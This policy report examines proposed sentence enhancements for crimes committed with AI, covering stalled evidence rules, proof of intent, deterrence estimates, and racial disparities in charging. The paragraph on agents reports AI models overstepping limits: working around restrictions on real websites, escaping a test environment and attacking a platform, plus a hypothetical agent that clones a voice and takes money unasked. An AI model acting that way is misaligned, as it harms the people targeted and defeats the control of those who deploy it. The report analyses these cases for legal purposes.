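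For some proposed crimes, prosecutors could not secure a conviction without proving that AI was used. Another part of SB 9 created an offence of distributing obscene images that appear to show a child, with a sentence of one to 15 years. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system created the image. A defendant could avoid conviction under that section by raising a reasonable doubt about whether someone had made the image with older editing software, though he might still face other charges.

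### The stalled evidence rules

American courts have no special federal rule for any of this evidence. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) distinguishes between material that everyone agrees came from AI and material that one side suspects is a deepfake. The federal judiciary's evidence committee has been working on a rule for each.

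Proposed Rule 707 deals with acknowledged AI output, which would include a deepfake detector's result. When an expert witness relies on such a result, Rule 702 already requires reliable methods, but it doesn't cover a police officer who simply runs the detector and reads out the result. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the revised draft of Rule 707 would normally require an expert in that situation too. The court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate, only in exceptional circumstances.

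The committee's notes suggest that a judge should ask whether anyone had tested the system in similar conditions, whether independent evaluators had examined it, and whether the other side could get access to it. A detector could easily fail this review if its maker keeps its workings and test results secret.

The second draft rule, 901(c), covers suspected deepfakes. A party who claims that an item is an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic.

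This rule would do little to help a prosecutor seeking an AI enhancement. It protects courts from fakes that somebody presents as genuine, but the prosecutor would present the recording as a fake and have to prove that AI made it. The rule could matter for other evidence in the same trial, such as a recorded conversation in which the defendant plans the scam, because he may claim that this recording is a deepfake. Audrey Mitchell, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, found few disputes of this kind so far and very inconsistent rulings, although some judges have shown strong displeasure at baseless claims.

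Neither rule is close to taking effect. The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, but in May 2026 it decided not to advance the rule and to consult technology experts in the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. One of the disagreements was over how to define AI, a problem legislators also face with a sentencing enhancement.

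One reason for the delay is that judges have seldom encountered the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reported that only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced a deepfake challenge. According to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, 55 percent of the judges without such experience wanted to amend the rules, compared with 5 of the 15 who had it. Fifteen people are too few to establish that experience makes judges less likely to want amendments, but the existing rules evidently haven't failed them often.

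An enhancement in the sentencing guidelines would avoid most of these arguments, because the federal evidence rules largely do not apply at sentencing. A judge may consider information that would be inadmissible at trial, as long as it is reasonably reliable. This makes an enhancement easier to apply, but a weak result from an AI detector could also add months to someone's sentence with less scrutiny than it would get at trial.

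### What did the defendant know?

A log of the defendant's own prompts would normally prove the knowing and intentional use that Georgia's bill required. Such use would be harder to prove against someone whose email program rewrote his sentences without alerting him.

Supreme Court decisions support both sides of the question of whether courts should read such a requirement into the federal fraud bill, which has none. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Court held that an identity thief must know that the identity belongs to a real person. In *Dean v. United States*, decided the same year, it upheld the longer minimum sentence for firing a gun during a robbery even though the gun went off by accident. A prosecutor could cite *Dean* to argue that a fraudster takes the risk that his tools contain AI. The comparison is imperfect because Dean knew he was holding a gun.

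Prosecutors might also have to prove that an accomplice knew about the AI. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that someone who assists an armed drug deal is guilty of the separate gun offence only if he knew about the gun in advance, while he could still walk away. If courts treated AI the same way, a man who collects cash from victims for a group that clones voices would escape the enhancement unless the prosecution could prove that he knew about the cloning.

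He would have less protection under the sentencing guidelines, which generally hold a member of a joint scheme responsible for what the others do to further it, if their actions are reasonably foreseeable and within the scope of what he agreed to. As AI becomes a normal part of fraud, a judge could find its use foreseeable in almost any scam. Italy's penal code takes a middle course, counting an aggravating factor against an offender who knew of it or was at fault for not knowing.

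Agents make intent even harder to prove because they can do things that nobody requested. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. That July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) had asked OpenAI to explain how its models escaped a testing environment and autonomously attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform. These incidents arose from the companies' own work, but a customer's agent could also go beyond its instructions.

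Suppose a business owner tells an AI agent to get overdue invoices paid, and it phones a customer's accountant using a clone of her boss's voice. If the owner neither wanted nor expected any deception, he lacks the intent that fraud requires, and without a fraud conviction, a court can't lengthen his sentence for using AI.

If the owner told the agent to send out false invoices for $500 each, he is guilty of fraud and knew he was using AI. Under Georgia's bill, that would be enough, and it would not matter that the agent cloned a voice and took $40,000 without being told to. A law that covered only cases where AI made the harm worse would be harder to apply. The AI did make it worse here, but the owner may not have wanted or foreseen this. A court would have to decide whether he should have expected it, which might depend on how often such agents were known to misbehave.

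An AI agent's log could provide much of the proof, since it would record what the defendant asked for and what the agent then did. If the defendant ran the agent on his own machine and wiped the log, the jury might have little evidence beyond his own account.

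## Would people who misuse AI be deterred, or would they switch tools?

Most people who misuse AI would have little reason to fear a sentence enhancement, because courts rarely sentence them. Under plausible assumptions, seven extra months for using AI would add about one day to the expected penalty for a fraud. The threat would be much larger for company employees and others who are easy to identify. Offenders who took the law seriously could often avoid the extra time by hiding their use of AI or switching to a tool that keeps no records. Either step could make them harder to catch for the crime itself.

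### A day per offence

Suppose one fraud in 100 leads to a sentence, prosecutors prove AI use in half of those cases, and the enhancement adds seven months. The expected add-on is then

0.01 × 0.5 × 7 months = 0.035 months

or about one day per fraud. If police instead raised the chance of a 30-month sentence from 1 to 1.5 percent, the expected penalty would rise by 0.15 months, or about four and a half days.

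How much more successful would the police have to be to match the enhancement? The enhancement adds p × q × Δ to the expected penalty, where p is the chance of a sentence, q the chance of proving AI use and Δ the extra time. If the usual sentence is S and the police raise p by a fraction g, they add g × p × S. The two are equal when

g = q × Δ / S

With the figures above, g is about 12 percent regardless of p. But a 12 percent increase in p is much easier to achieve when p is low. If one fraud in 100 leads to a sentence, the increase requires one more sentence for every 860 frauds. If one in two does, it requires about six more for every 100. An enhancement therefore makes most sense for crimes whose perpetrators usually get caught.

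### Organized fraud abroad

The FBI says organized groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, to which Americans reported losing $7.2 billion in 2025. As many as 300,000 people work in scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, according to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026). Many of them answered fake job advertisements and now work under threats and abuse. A longer sentence cannot deter someone who is forced to send scam messages, because he doesn't choose the software and can't resign. It could only add to his punishment if an American court convicted him.

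The bosses do have a choice, but they are well protected. Amerhauser and Goodwin (2026), in *A World of Deceit*, name political protection as one of six factors that strengthen scam centres around the world. They also found scam operations inside prisons and pre-trial detention centres, so even confinement doesn't stop some people from offending. A UN report in July 2026 concluded that the Southeast Asian groups were outpacing crackdowns and exploiting corruption (AsiaOne, *Crime gangs snare more than $113b in scams in Asia-Pacific, UN says*, 2026). Some gangs have also relocated (Geo News, *Crime gangs snare more than $88bn in scams in Asia-Pacific, says UN*, 2026).

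Police have had more success against call centres in India. In 2025 the FBI received just over 80,000 complaints about the two frauds most typical of call centres, fake technical support and government impersonation. That year, its joint operations with Indian police led to about 175 arrests, or one for every 460 complaints.

This ratio understates the risk to an individual scammer, because each one has many victims. In December 2025, Indian police arrested six people in Noida on suspicion of defrauding more than 600 Americans, which is about 100 victims per arrest. But many victims never file a complaint. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost over seven times as much to online crime as they reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026).

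Even these arrests would rarely lead to an American sentencing enhancement. Indian courts would normally try people arrested in India, and they would apply Indian law. Two extra offense levels in the US guidelines would matter only to someone who was extradited or traveled to the United States.

### Fraudsters at home

The most detailed figures on the chance of being charged come from England and Wales. The table combines the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* with survey estimates from the Office for National Statistics, both for the year to March 2025. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves out fraud and computer misuse because police are moving to a new reporting system.

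| Stage | Fraud | Computer misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents (survey estimate) | 4.2 million | 692,000 |
| Recorded offences | 1,225,778 | 55,576 |
| Offences referred to police forces | 50,715 | 2,202 |
| Offences that led to a charge | 5,530 | 61 |
| Recorded offences per charge | 222 | 911 |

The rows don't all cover the same crimes. For example, the survey leaves out frauds against businesses, and a charge in one year may concern a fraud from an earlier one. Even so, police charged someone for fewer than one recorded fraud in 200, and not everyone they charge goes to prison.

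Fraudsters in the country run a higher risk than this, because more than two-thirds of scams originate abroad, according to The Paypers' *UK government launches online crime centre in new fraud strategy*. If that share holds for recorded frauds, and if everyone charged was in the country, roughly one in 75 domestic frauds led to a charge. The assumption that one fraud in 100 leads to a sentence is therefore reasonable for domestic offenders but far too high for fraud as a whole.

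Robbers who use guns are much more likely to be charged. In the same year, 17.6 percent of robberies with a firearm led to a charge, compared with 7.5 percent of those without one. The Home Office suggests that charge rates for gun crimes may be higher because the crimes are more serious. A robber with a gun therefore has much more reason to think about his sentence than a fraudster using AI does.

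Most fraud cases end before a detective sees them. The national fraud bureau passes a case to a police force only when there is a viable lead, which about 4 percent of recorded frauds had in 2024–25. Of the 42,847 fraud cases closed with an outcome, 13 percent ended in a charge. In another 30 percent, police had a suspect and a cooperative victim but not enough evidence. A sentence enhancement would not help with these cases, because it would give prosecutors one more fact to prove.

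A persistent fraudster is still quite likely to be caught eventually. If each fraud carries an independent 1 percent risk of a sentence, someone who commits 100 frauds has a 63 percent chance of being sentenced at least once. But he serves the add-on only once, so its expected length is about two months for all 100 frauds. At $4,000 each, the frauds would have earned him $400,000.

The National Crime Agency, which leads Britain's work against organized crime, reports that fraud convictions rose 27 percent over three years, while open investigations rose 75 percent. By the equation above, a 27 percent increase in the chance of a sentence would raise the expected penalty more than twice as much as the enhancement would. However, the survey estimate of fraud rose 31 percent in one year, so the chance of conviction for any one fraud may not have risen at all.

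Police can more easily catch the couriers who collect gold or cash from victims' homes, because couriers have to appear in person, but they may know nothing about the AI. The FBI received about 725 complaints about gold couriers in 2025, with losses of $312 million.

### Intruders into computer systems

People who break into computers have even less to fear. Police in England and Wales brought charges for 61 computer misuse offences in 2024–25, down from 147 the year before, although recorded offences rose by 36 percent. They never identified a suspect in 68 percent of the cases they closed. Many of the offences were takeovers of ordinary email and social media accounts, so the odds of being charged may be different for someone who attacks a hospital or a bank.

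Hackers seem to take an interest in the law. The appendix to *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) reproduces dozens of posts from a hacker forum between 2008 and 2011. Users compared different countries' laws and asked whether police would act on a complaint from abroad. One wrote that a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with traffic, could bring up to ten years in prison in Britain. Another answered a question about Swiss law by writing, "No one ever gets caught so it doesn't matter."

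Some of them greatly overestimated the risk. One user put the chance of police action at 10 to 20 percent in the United States and 40 to 50 percent in Europe, many times the charge rates in the table. If many intruders believed this, a longer sentence might deter them more than the true figures suggest. But the researchers chose these posts as illustrations, and the posts are at least 15 years old, so we can't infer from them what a typical intruder believes now.

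News of a sentencing enhancement for AI use, and advice on how to avoid it, would probably spread faster on such a forum than among first-time fraudsters.

Some intruders are also backed by a government. According to the FBI, North Korea reportedly sent thousands of IT workers around the world to get remote jobs by deception, and some of them used their access to steal company data. These workers presumably fear their own government much more than an American judge.

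### Sexual deepfakes

People who make sexual deepfakes often know the victim, and many of them are minors who target classmates. These offenders should be easier for police to find than anonymous scammers, because the victim may already suspect who did it and the court is in the same town.

An easily identified suspect doesn't guarantee a prosecution. The closest figures in the Home Office's bulletin are for stalking and harassment, where 4.1 percent of offences led to a charge. Police closed another 41 percent because the victim did not support further action. A girl who wants a fake picture of herself to disappear may also be reluctant to have lawyers discuss it in court.

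An enhancement is especially unlikely to deter minors. Juvenile courts generally have their own sentencing rules, so extra months written for adults often wouldn't apply. Even if they did, a 15-year-old who makes a fake nude of a classmate probably wouldn't be thinking about court. Lee and McCrary found that young people in Florida barely changed their behaviour when they turned 18, even though their expected sentences more than tripled.

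Adults are more likely to be deterred. A man who makes sexual deepfakes of his former partner is an obvious suspect, and if he has no criminal record, he might otherwise expect to avoid prison. Nagin thinks a short prison term deters best in that situation. The man may also lack the skill to make a convincing fake by hand, so if the law deterred him from using AI, he might not make one at all. But if almost everyone who commits this crime now uses AI, a higher penalty for the crime itself would have the same effect.

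### Company staff

Employees meet the conditions for deterrence best. For example, a bookkeeper might use her company's AI assistant to produce invoices from a supplier that doesn't exist. The account is in her name, and her employer may have the logs, which it can voluntarily give to the police. She lives near the court and has a career to lose. Her employer can also tell her about the law in a training session, which nobody can do for a scammer in Myanmar.

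The next table gives the expected add-on for several invented offenders. The probabilities are guesses, informed where possible by the figures above.

| Offender | Chance of a sentence | Chance of proving AI use | Extra time | Expected add-on per offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected scam boss abroad | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 7 months | 3 minutes |
| Intruder | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 7 months | 2.5 hours |
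| Domestic fraudster | 1 in 100 | 50% | 7 months | 1 day |
| Domestic fraudster, two-year add-on | 1 in 100 | 50% | 24 months | Nearly 4 days |
| Adult who makes deepfakes of a former partner | 1 in 20 | 80% | 7 months | 8 to 9 days |
| Bookkeeper | 1 in 2 | 90% | 7 months | 96 days |

The bookkeeper's expected add-on is about 90 times the domestic fraudster's under the same law. Tripling the sentence increase, as in the fourth row, changes the expected add-on much less than moving to an offender who is likely to be caught.

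The figure for the bookkeeper could easily be too high. Companies sometimes prefer to dismiss a dishonest employee quietly, which leaves no sentence to increase. Even without an enhancement, she risks losing her job and her reputation, and if those risks haven't stopped her, seven more months might not either. She also knows how to forge an invoice without AI, so she might do that to avoid the enhancement and still steal the money.

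### Is AI still worth using?

An offender who already intends to commit a crime has reason to avoid AI only if the expected add-on costs him more than AI saves him. Let v be the amount he would pay to avoid a month in prison, and s the time and money that AI saves him per offence, plus any extra takings. He should still use AI when

s > p × q × Δ × v

Suppose v is $10,000. The add-on costs the domestic fraudster about $350 per offence. If he normally takes $4,000 from each victim, a cloned voice is worth using if it increases his takings by more than about 9 percent. The add-on costs the scam boss about 70 cents. It costs the bookkeeper $31,500, far more than she could save by having AI write a few invoices.

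The calculation looks similar when measured in hours. Writing 200 personal messages by hand, at ten minutes each, takes a fraudster about 33 hours. If AI does the job in one hour and the messages produce one victim, he saves about 32 hours of work in exchange for about one day of expected prison time. Most people would much rather work for a day than spend it in prison. But he saves the time immediately and with certainty, while prison is unlikely and would come years later.

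These figures also suggest that the law would be most likely to persuade people to give up AI when they gain little from it, as when someone has a chatbot correct the spelling in one letter. Those who use AI to reach thousands of victims would be least likely to give it up, because it saves them the most.

### Ways to avoid the penalty

A sentence enhancement for using AI applies only if prosecutors can prove the AI use. An offender can therefore reduce the risk of a longer sentence by leaving less evidence of that use, without giving up AI.

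| Response to the law | Does AI still add to the harm? | Likely effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Run an open-weight model privately | Yes | No provider logs |
| Use a service in another country | Yes | Logs may exist, but investigators may not get them |
| Use a stolen account | Yes | Logs point to the wrong person |
| Hide the signs of AI use | Yes | AI use becomes harder to prove |
| Go back to working by hand | No | No AI logs, but fewer crimes to investigate |

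Only the last response reduces the harm that AI adds, and even then the offender may keep committing the crime, but more slowly. Using a stolen account would create another victim, the account's owner, who might have to explain to the police the scam messages written with his account.

Losing the logs could lower an offender's expected penalty by more than the enhancement raises it. Before the law, the domestic fraudster with a 1 percent chance of a 30-month sentence faces an expected penalty of about 9.1 days. The enhancement raises it to 10.2 days if he keeps using the same tool. Suppose instead that he switches to a model without logs, and the chance of proving AI use falls from 50 to 10 percent. Because the logs would also have helped prove the fraud, his chance of any sentence falls from 1 to 0.9 percent. His expected penalty is then 8.4 days, less than before the law.

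Even before the law, switching would have saved him 0.9 days. With the enhancement, it saves him 1.8 days, so the law roughly doubles his incentive to switch. That would matter only to people who had considered switching and found it slightly too much trouble.

Many people don't know sentencing law, so longer sentences are less likely to deter them or make them switch tools. Those who do read up on the law are likely to be the more careful and experienced offenders, who are also best able to hide what they do.

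A change of tool could also make the crime worse. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how much help 14 language models gave with fraud and cybercrime. Across 20,088 tests, the models' safeguards had a significant effect on how much useful information they provided. A fraudster who switched from a service with strong safeguards to a model with weak ones might get help that the first service would have refused. However, the study did not observe criminals choosing between models.

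Legislators could respond by penalizing the tools themselves. Many countries already make it a crime to produce, distribute or possess hacking tools with criminal intent. But Wang, Geng and Kim (2024) point out in *Chilling Effect of the Enforcement of Computer Misuse Act* that the same technology often has legitimate uses in security, so courts have difficulty recognizing an illegal tool. The problem would be much worse with a general language model, since nearly everything people do with it is legal.

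Researchers know very little about how people who misuse AI respond to penalties. *Unintentional Consequences* (2025) compared cybercrime-related behaviour in the year before and the year after the release of generative AI models, but it studied the effect of the technology, not of punishment. Switching between AI tools would also be hard to measure because, as Mai notes, incident reports rarely specify which model the offender used.

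### When countries cooperate

The closest causal evidence concerns the Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty whose members agree to outlaw certain computer crimes and help one another investigate them. Hui and colleagues examined denial-of-service attacks on computers in 106 countries, recorded on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Twenty-three of the countries had signed the treaty, 12 of them with reservations about parts of it. The researchers also compiled each country's own cybercrime laws, which could also have affected the number of attacks.

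Enforcing the treaty reduced attacks by 11.8 percent on average, according to a summary by the researchers' university, HKUST (2017). The reduction was as large as 68.7 percent in countries that enforced it without reservations, while countries that enforced it with reservations saw no decline. Refusing to preserve stored computer data for investigators in other countries seemed to be a particularly important reservation.

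This is fairly good evidence that online offenders respond to the law. But the treaty mainly made it easier to catch people across borders. Countries that joined but limited their cooperation got no measurable benefit, so a stricter law seems not to have been enough by itself. The result therefore supports raising the chance of punishment much more than it supports longer sentences.

The study also has limits. Countries choose whether to cooperate fully, and those that did may have improved their police or network security at the same time. Denial-of-service attacks in the 2000s also differed from AI-assisted fraud, because an attacker could pick a new target in another country within minutes, whereas a scammer who has spent weeks gaining a victim's trust cannot easily replace her.

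Some attackers picked new targets. Attacks increased in countries that did not enforce the treaty, and the gap between the two groups widened over time. This complicates the estimates. Suppose two countries suffer 100 attacks each, and one joins the treaty. If attackers move 12 attacks to the other country, the counts become 88 and 112. The gap is now 24 attacks, although the total is still 200. The researchers concluded that if only some countries enforced the treaty, its deterrent effect would be ambiguous at best.

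An AI enhancement in a single state could produce the same illusion if phone scammers simply called people in neighbouring states instead.

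## Who would be charged, and would the law fall evenly?

Prosecutors would largely decide who gets extra time for using AI, because they can file an enhancement, threaten to file it or leave it out. Research on gun, drug and repeat-offender laws often finds that Black defendants are more likely to face such penalties, although differences in arrests and criminal records explain much of the gap. There are no data yet on AI enhancements by demographic group. The pattern could differ from the one under gun laws, because fraud and deepfake cases involve a different mix of defendants.

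### How a dropped enhancement can lengthen a sentence

About 97 percent of federal convictions come from guilty pleas, according to *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (Rehavi and Starr, 2014). Most defendants would therefore first face an AI enhancement in plea negotiations rather than at trial.

Suppose a prosecutor offers a man 18 months in prison if he admits to a voice-cloning fraud. His lawyer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a jury would convict him, and that he would then get the same 18 months. On average, a trial would cost him

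0.6 × 18 = 10.8 months

so he refuses. Now suppose the state has a two-year add-on for using AI, and the prosecutor has an 80 percent chance of proving AI use if the jury convicts him of the fraud. A trial would then cost him

0.6 × (18 + 0.8 × 24) = 22.3 months

The prosecutor offers to drop the add-on, and the man accepts the 18 months. Court records show an ordinary fraud sentence, although he would have gone to trial without the new law.

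Counting only enhanced sentences would therefore underestimate the law's effect, and the earlier formula for the expected penalty has the same omission. The threat of an add-on might strengthen deterrence a little if offenders knew about it. But it puts as much pressure to plead guilty on an innocent man with a 60 percent chance of conviction as on a guilty man with the same chance.

Prosecutors can also drop the underlying charge and keep the add-on. The two-year federal add-on for identity theft applies only when the offender also committed another felony. Yet in fiscal year 2016, 11.3 percent of the people sentenced under it had no other conviction, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Mandatory Minimum Penalties for Federal Identity Theft Offenses* (2018). Their sentences averaged 22 months, compared with 54 months for the rest. For the federal gun add-on, the U.S. Sentencing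 Commission (2018) reported that 14.5 percent had no other conviction, and that their sentences averaged 99 months, compared with 159 months for the rest. People who got these deals had probably committed less serious crimes, so bargaining doesn't explain the whole difference.

An increase in the sentencing guidelines is even easier to bargain away. Federal plea agreements often include an agreed version of the facts, and most judges say they typically defer to it, as Rehavi and Starr note. A probation officer also gives the judge a report, but prepares it partly in consultation with the prosecutor. If the agreement leaves out the cloned voice, the judge may never consider the two extra levels.

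Heavier punishment can also make convictions less likely. *Responses to More Severe Punishment in the Courtroom* (Tsuchimoto and Dušek, 2009) estimates that state laws requiring offenders to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences reduced the probability that an arrest ended in conviction by 25 percent, partly because courts dismissed more cases and fewer defendants pleaded guilty. A sentence add-on for using AI would probably reduce convictions less, because prosecutors could drop it in exchange for a guilty plea. If a prosecutor's office forbade that, as Detroit's did with guns, more defendants might go to trial.

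### Charging around the law

Some prosecutors avoid a harsh law by charging a lesser crime. In *Making the Crime Fit the Penalty*, Bjerk (2005) found that prosecutors in states with three-strikes laws became significantly more likely to reduce a felony arrest to a misdemeanor charge when a conviction for the original felony would have led to a three-strikes sentence. Bjerk calculated that researchers who ignore this can overstate the laws' effect on average sentences by almost 30 percent, because the people who escaped the law are missing from their comparison.

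In gun cases, prosecutors can "swallow the gun", which means leaving it out of the charges. Rehavi and Starr give the example of a burglar with a gun in his car. The prosecutor can argue that he carried it during and in relation to a violent crime, which would add at least five years to his sentence, or can charge only the burglary. Prosecutors would find it even easier to ignore a defendant's use of a chatbot.

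Prosecutors would often have good reason to leave out the AI enhancement, especially when the use of AI was trivial. But they rarely have to explain such decisions, so outsiders can't easily check whether they leave it out equally often for everyone.

### Is the difference in the crimes or in the charges?

If a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants receive an enhancement, Black defendants may have committed the qualifying conduct more often, or prosecutors may have treated similar cases differently. Raw percentages can't distinguish between these explanations.

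Rehavi and Starr studied the racial gap in federal sentences by following 36,659 men from arrest to sentence. The men had been arrested for violent, property, fraud, weapons and public-order offences, and their cases reached prosecutors in fiscal years 2006 to 2008. Federal sentences at about that time averaged 90 months for Black defendants and 55 months for white defendants. Most of the gap in their sample disappeared when Rehavi and Starr compared men in the same districts with similar arrest offences and criminal histories, but a gap of about 9 percent remained.

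Much of the remaining gap seems to come from the prosecutor's first charging decision. Black men's odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum were 1.75 times those of white men in similar cases. For the average defendant, this raised the probability of such a charge by 5 percentage points. That decision alone could account for more than half of the unexplained difference in sentences.

Studies that look only at sentencing tend to miss unequal charging. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, point out that such studies compare defendants with the same recommended sentence, which itself depends on charges and plea bargains. If a prosecutor files an AI enhancement against one fraudster but not against another who did the same thing, their recommended sentences differ, so a study of this kind would treat them as having committed different crimes and find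 nothing unfair.

Arrest records are a better starting point, but they still only roughly measure what someone did. Two men arrested for the same offence may have behaved quite differently. The 9 percent figure also leaves out any bias in whom police arrested or what they wrote down.

### A cluster at 280 grams

*Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (Tuttle, 2025) uses a change in federal crack-cocaine law to study prosecutors' choices. In 2010, Congress raised the amount that triggers a ten-year minimum sentence from 50 grams to 280 grams. The share of cases involving between 280 and 290 grams then rose from about 0.5 percent to 3.8 percent. The increase was 1.4 percentage points for white defendants and 3.4 points for Black and Hispanic defendants.

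Prosecutors can legally influence the recorded amount, because it doesn't have to match what police seized. They can include drugs that an informant described or that other members of a conspiracy sold.

Tuttle found no cluster at 280 grams in drug seizure records, so neither dealers nor police seem to have caused it. The cluster did appear in prosecutors' case files, and about 30 percent of prosecutors were responsible for it. Before 2010, the amounts between 60 and 280 grams were nearly identical for white defendants and for Black and Hispanic defendants, which makes it unlikely that one group was selling more. The data included only 544 white defendants after 2010, but a gap this large appeared in only six of Tuttle's 500 simulations of what chance alone would produce.

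The racial gap was larger in states where people more often searched Google for a racial slur. This suggests that prejudice played a part, but the states also differ in many other ways.

An AI enhancement would give prosecutors more discretion than a drug threshold, which is set by weight. They would have to decide, without any similar measurement, whether a chatbot's help counted as "use" or whether a fake was "insidious".

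### Studies that find smaller gaps

A 2015 working paper for the Bureau of Justice Statistics looked for manipulated amounts across all drugs and concluded that the practice did not affect Black and Hispanic defendants differently from other defendants. Tuttle objects that most drug thresholds are round numbers, such as 50 or 500 grams, where cases would cluster even without manipulation. The criticism is fair, but it also means that the clearest evidence of manipulation comes from a single drug.

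California has more than 100 sentence enhancements. *Sentence Enhancements in California* (Bird, Gill and colleagues, 2023) examined 231,785 prison admissions from 2015 to 2022 and found that about 40 percent involved at least one enhancement. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group's share with an enhancement and the share for white people. Each row also includes the adjustments from the rows above it.

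| Adjustment | Black people | Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from sex | +7.1 | +1.3 |
| Age, earlier prison terms, number of convictions and seriousness | +1.4 | −0.8 |
| Most serious offence | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| County | +3.1 | +1.0 |

Case characteristics explain more than half of the Black-white gap. It widens again in the last row, probably because Black defendants were more often sentenced in counties that use enhancements less, and this had partly hidden the differences within each county.

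The remaining 3.1 points could be too high, because Bird and colleagues did not have complete criminal records. They could also be too low, because the study covers only people who went to prison and treats the offence of conviction as given, although prosecutors help determine it.

There is good evidence that charging can add to racial disparity, but the size of the effect varies a lot between laws, places and periods. The Judicial Council of California (2025) compared similar defendants among people arrested for felonies in the state between 2014 and 2024, and found signs that some racial disparities were shrinking.

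### The identity-theft add-on

The federal identity-theft add-on may be a better guide to an AI enhancement than gun laws, because it punishes a particular way of committing fraud. Prosecutors don't use it in every case that involves a stolen identity. In fiscal year 2016, 53.4 percent of identity-theft offenders were convicted under it, up from 21.9 percent ten years earlier.

The rate was 63.1 percent for Black offenders, 47.8 percent for white offenders and 41.1 percent for Hispanic offenders, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. If Black offenders had had the same rate as white offenders, about 140 fewer people would have had such a conviction that year. These are raw figures, so they don't establish that prosecutors treated similar cases differently. For example, Black offenders may have stolen more money or used more identities.

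The racial mix of people convicted under the add-on has also changed. Black people made up 40 percent in fiscal year 2010, 59 percent in 2016 and 51 percent in 2025, according to U.S. Sentencing Commission reports, the latest of which is *18 U.S.C. § 1028A Aggravated Identity Theft*. One year's figures for an AI enhancement would therefore be a poor guide to its long-term effect.

### When almost everyone qualifies

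Prosecutors would have more choice about whom to punish for using AI as more offenders used it. Suppose they file the enhancement against 180 of 1,000 fraud defendants. If 200 of the 1,000 used AI, that is nine in ten of those eligible, but if 900 did, it is only one in five. A law that covers any use of AI would give prosecutors no reason to choose one eligible defendant over another.

Prosecutors would presumably often choose the worst frauds. But they might also choose defendants who refuse to plead guilty, or whose chats happen to be on a seized phone. If prosecutors differed as much as they did in Tuttle's study, the outcome might depend on which one got the case.

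Courts could instead apply the enhancement to nearly everyone, as they do with the old increase for using a computer, which would at least treat defendants more evenly.

The groups most affected would depend heavily on which crimes prosecutors applied the enhancement to. The next table shows the race of people sentenced in federal courts in fiscal year 2025. It combines the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Race of Sentenced Individuals by Type of Crime* with its figures for identity theft and for gun add-ons (*18 U.S.C. § 924(c) Firearms Offenses*).

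| Crime or add-on | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms crimes | 20% | 57% | 20% |
| Gun add-on | 15% | 58% | 23% |
| Fraud, theft and embezzlement | 36% | 38% | 20% |
| Identity-theft add-on | 27% | 51% | 18% |
| Child sexual abuse images | 73% | 6% | 16% |
| Stalking and harassment | 58% | 16% | 14% |

If prosecutors used an AI enhancement mainly for sexual images and harassment, most defendants who faced it might be white. If they used it mainly for fraud, the figures for identity theft suggest that Black defendants could be overrepresented, even compared with other fraud defendants. The mix of defendants may be different in state courts, where laws like Georgia's would apply.

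### Who leaves the evidence?

The enhancement would probably fall hardest on people who use well-known services under their own names. Suppose courts convict 100 fraudsters who used an ordinary chatbot and 100 who ran private models. If prosecutors can prove AI use by half of the first group and a tenth of the second, 60 people would get longer sentences, and 50 of them would be chatbot users. The fraudsters who ran private models may have done just as much damage.

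A defendant's money would matter too. Someone who shared an account may need an expert to explain that the account's log doesn't show who was typing. A federal judge can approve public money for a poor defendant's expert if the defense lawyer shows that one is necessary, but the lawyer first has to recognize the problem and ask.

An expert could help a defendant even if the case never went to trial. In the earlier plea example, suppose an expert's report reduces the chance that prosecutors can prove the man used AI from 80 to 40 percent. His expected sentence at trial falls from 22.3 to 16.6 months, so he can refuse the 18-month offer and ask for a better one. Without an expert, a defendant facing the same evidence would probably accept the 18 months.

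Detection software could add another inequality if it makes more mistakes with some people than with others. In 2023, researchers at Stanford tested seven text detectors on 91 essays by people taking an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61 percent of these essays to AI, but they made few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren.

Those detectors are now out of date, and the bias isn't inevitable. In 2024, researchers at the testing company ETS trained detectors on essays from a graduate admissions exam and found no bias against non-native speakers. But a detector that is unbiased on exam essays may still be biased on scam emails. Before a court lengthened someone's sentence because of a detector, it would need to know how often that detector wrongly flags people who write or speak like the defendant.

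### Teenagers and classmates

School deepfakes are among the easiest AI crimes to prove. A boy who posts a fake nude picture of a classmate in a group chat may leave copies on 30 phones, and he probably made it with an app linked to his own account. In December 2023, police in Miami arrested two boys, aged 13 and 14, on felony charges over AI-generated nude pictures of their classmates.

Whether such a case reaches a prosecutor may depend on whether the head teacher calls the police or handles it at school. The victim's family may also have to push for an investigation. Two boys who did the same thing could therefore face very different consequences before anyone considered an enhancement.

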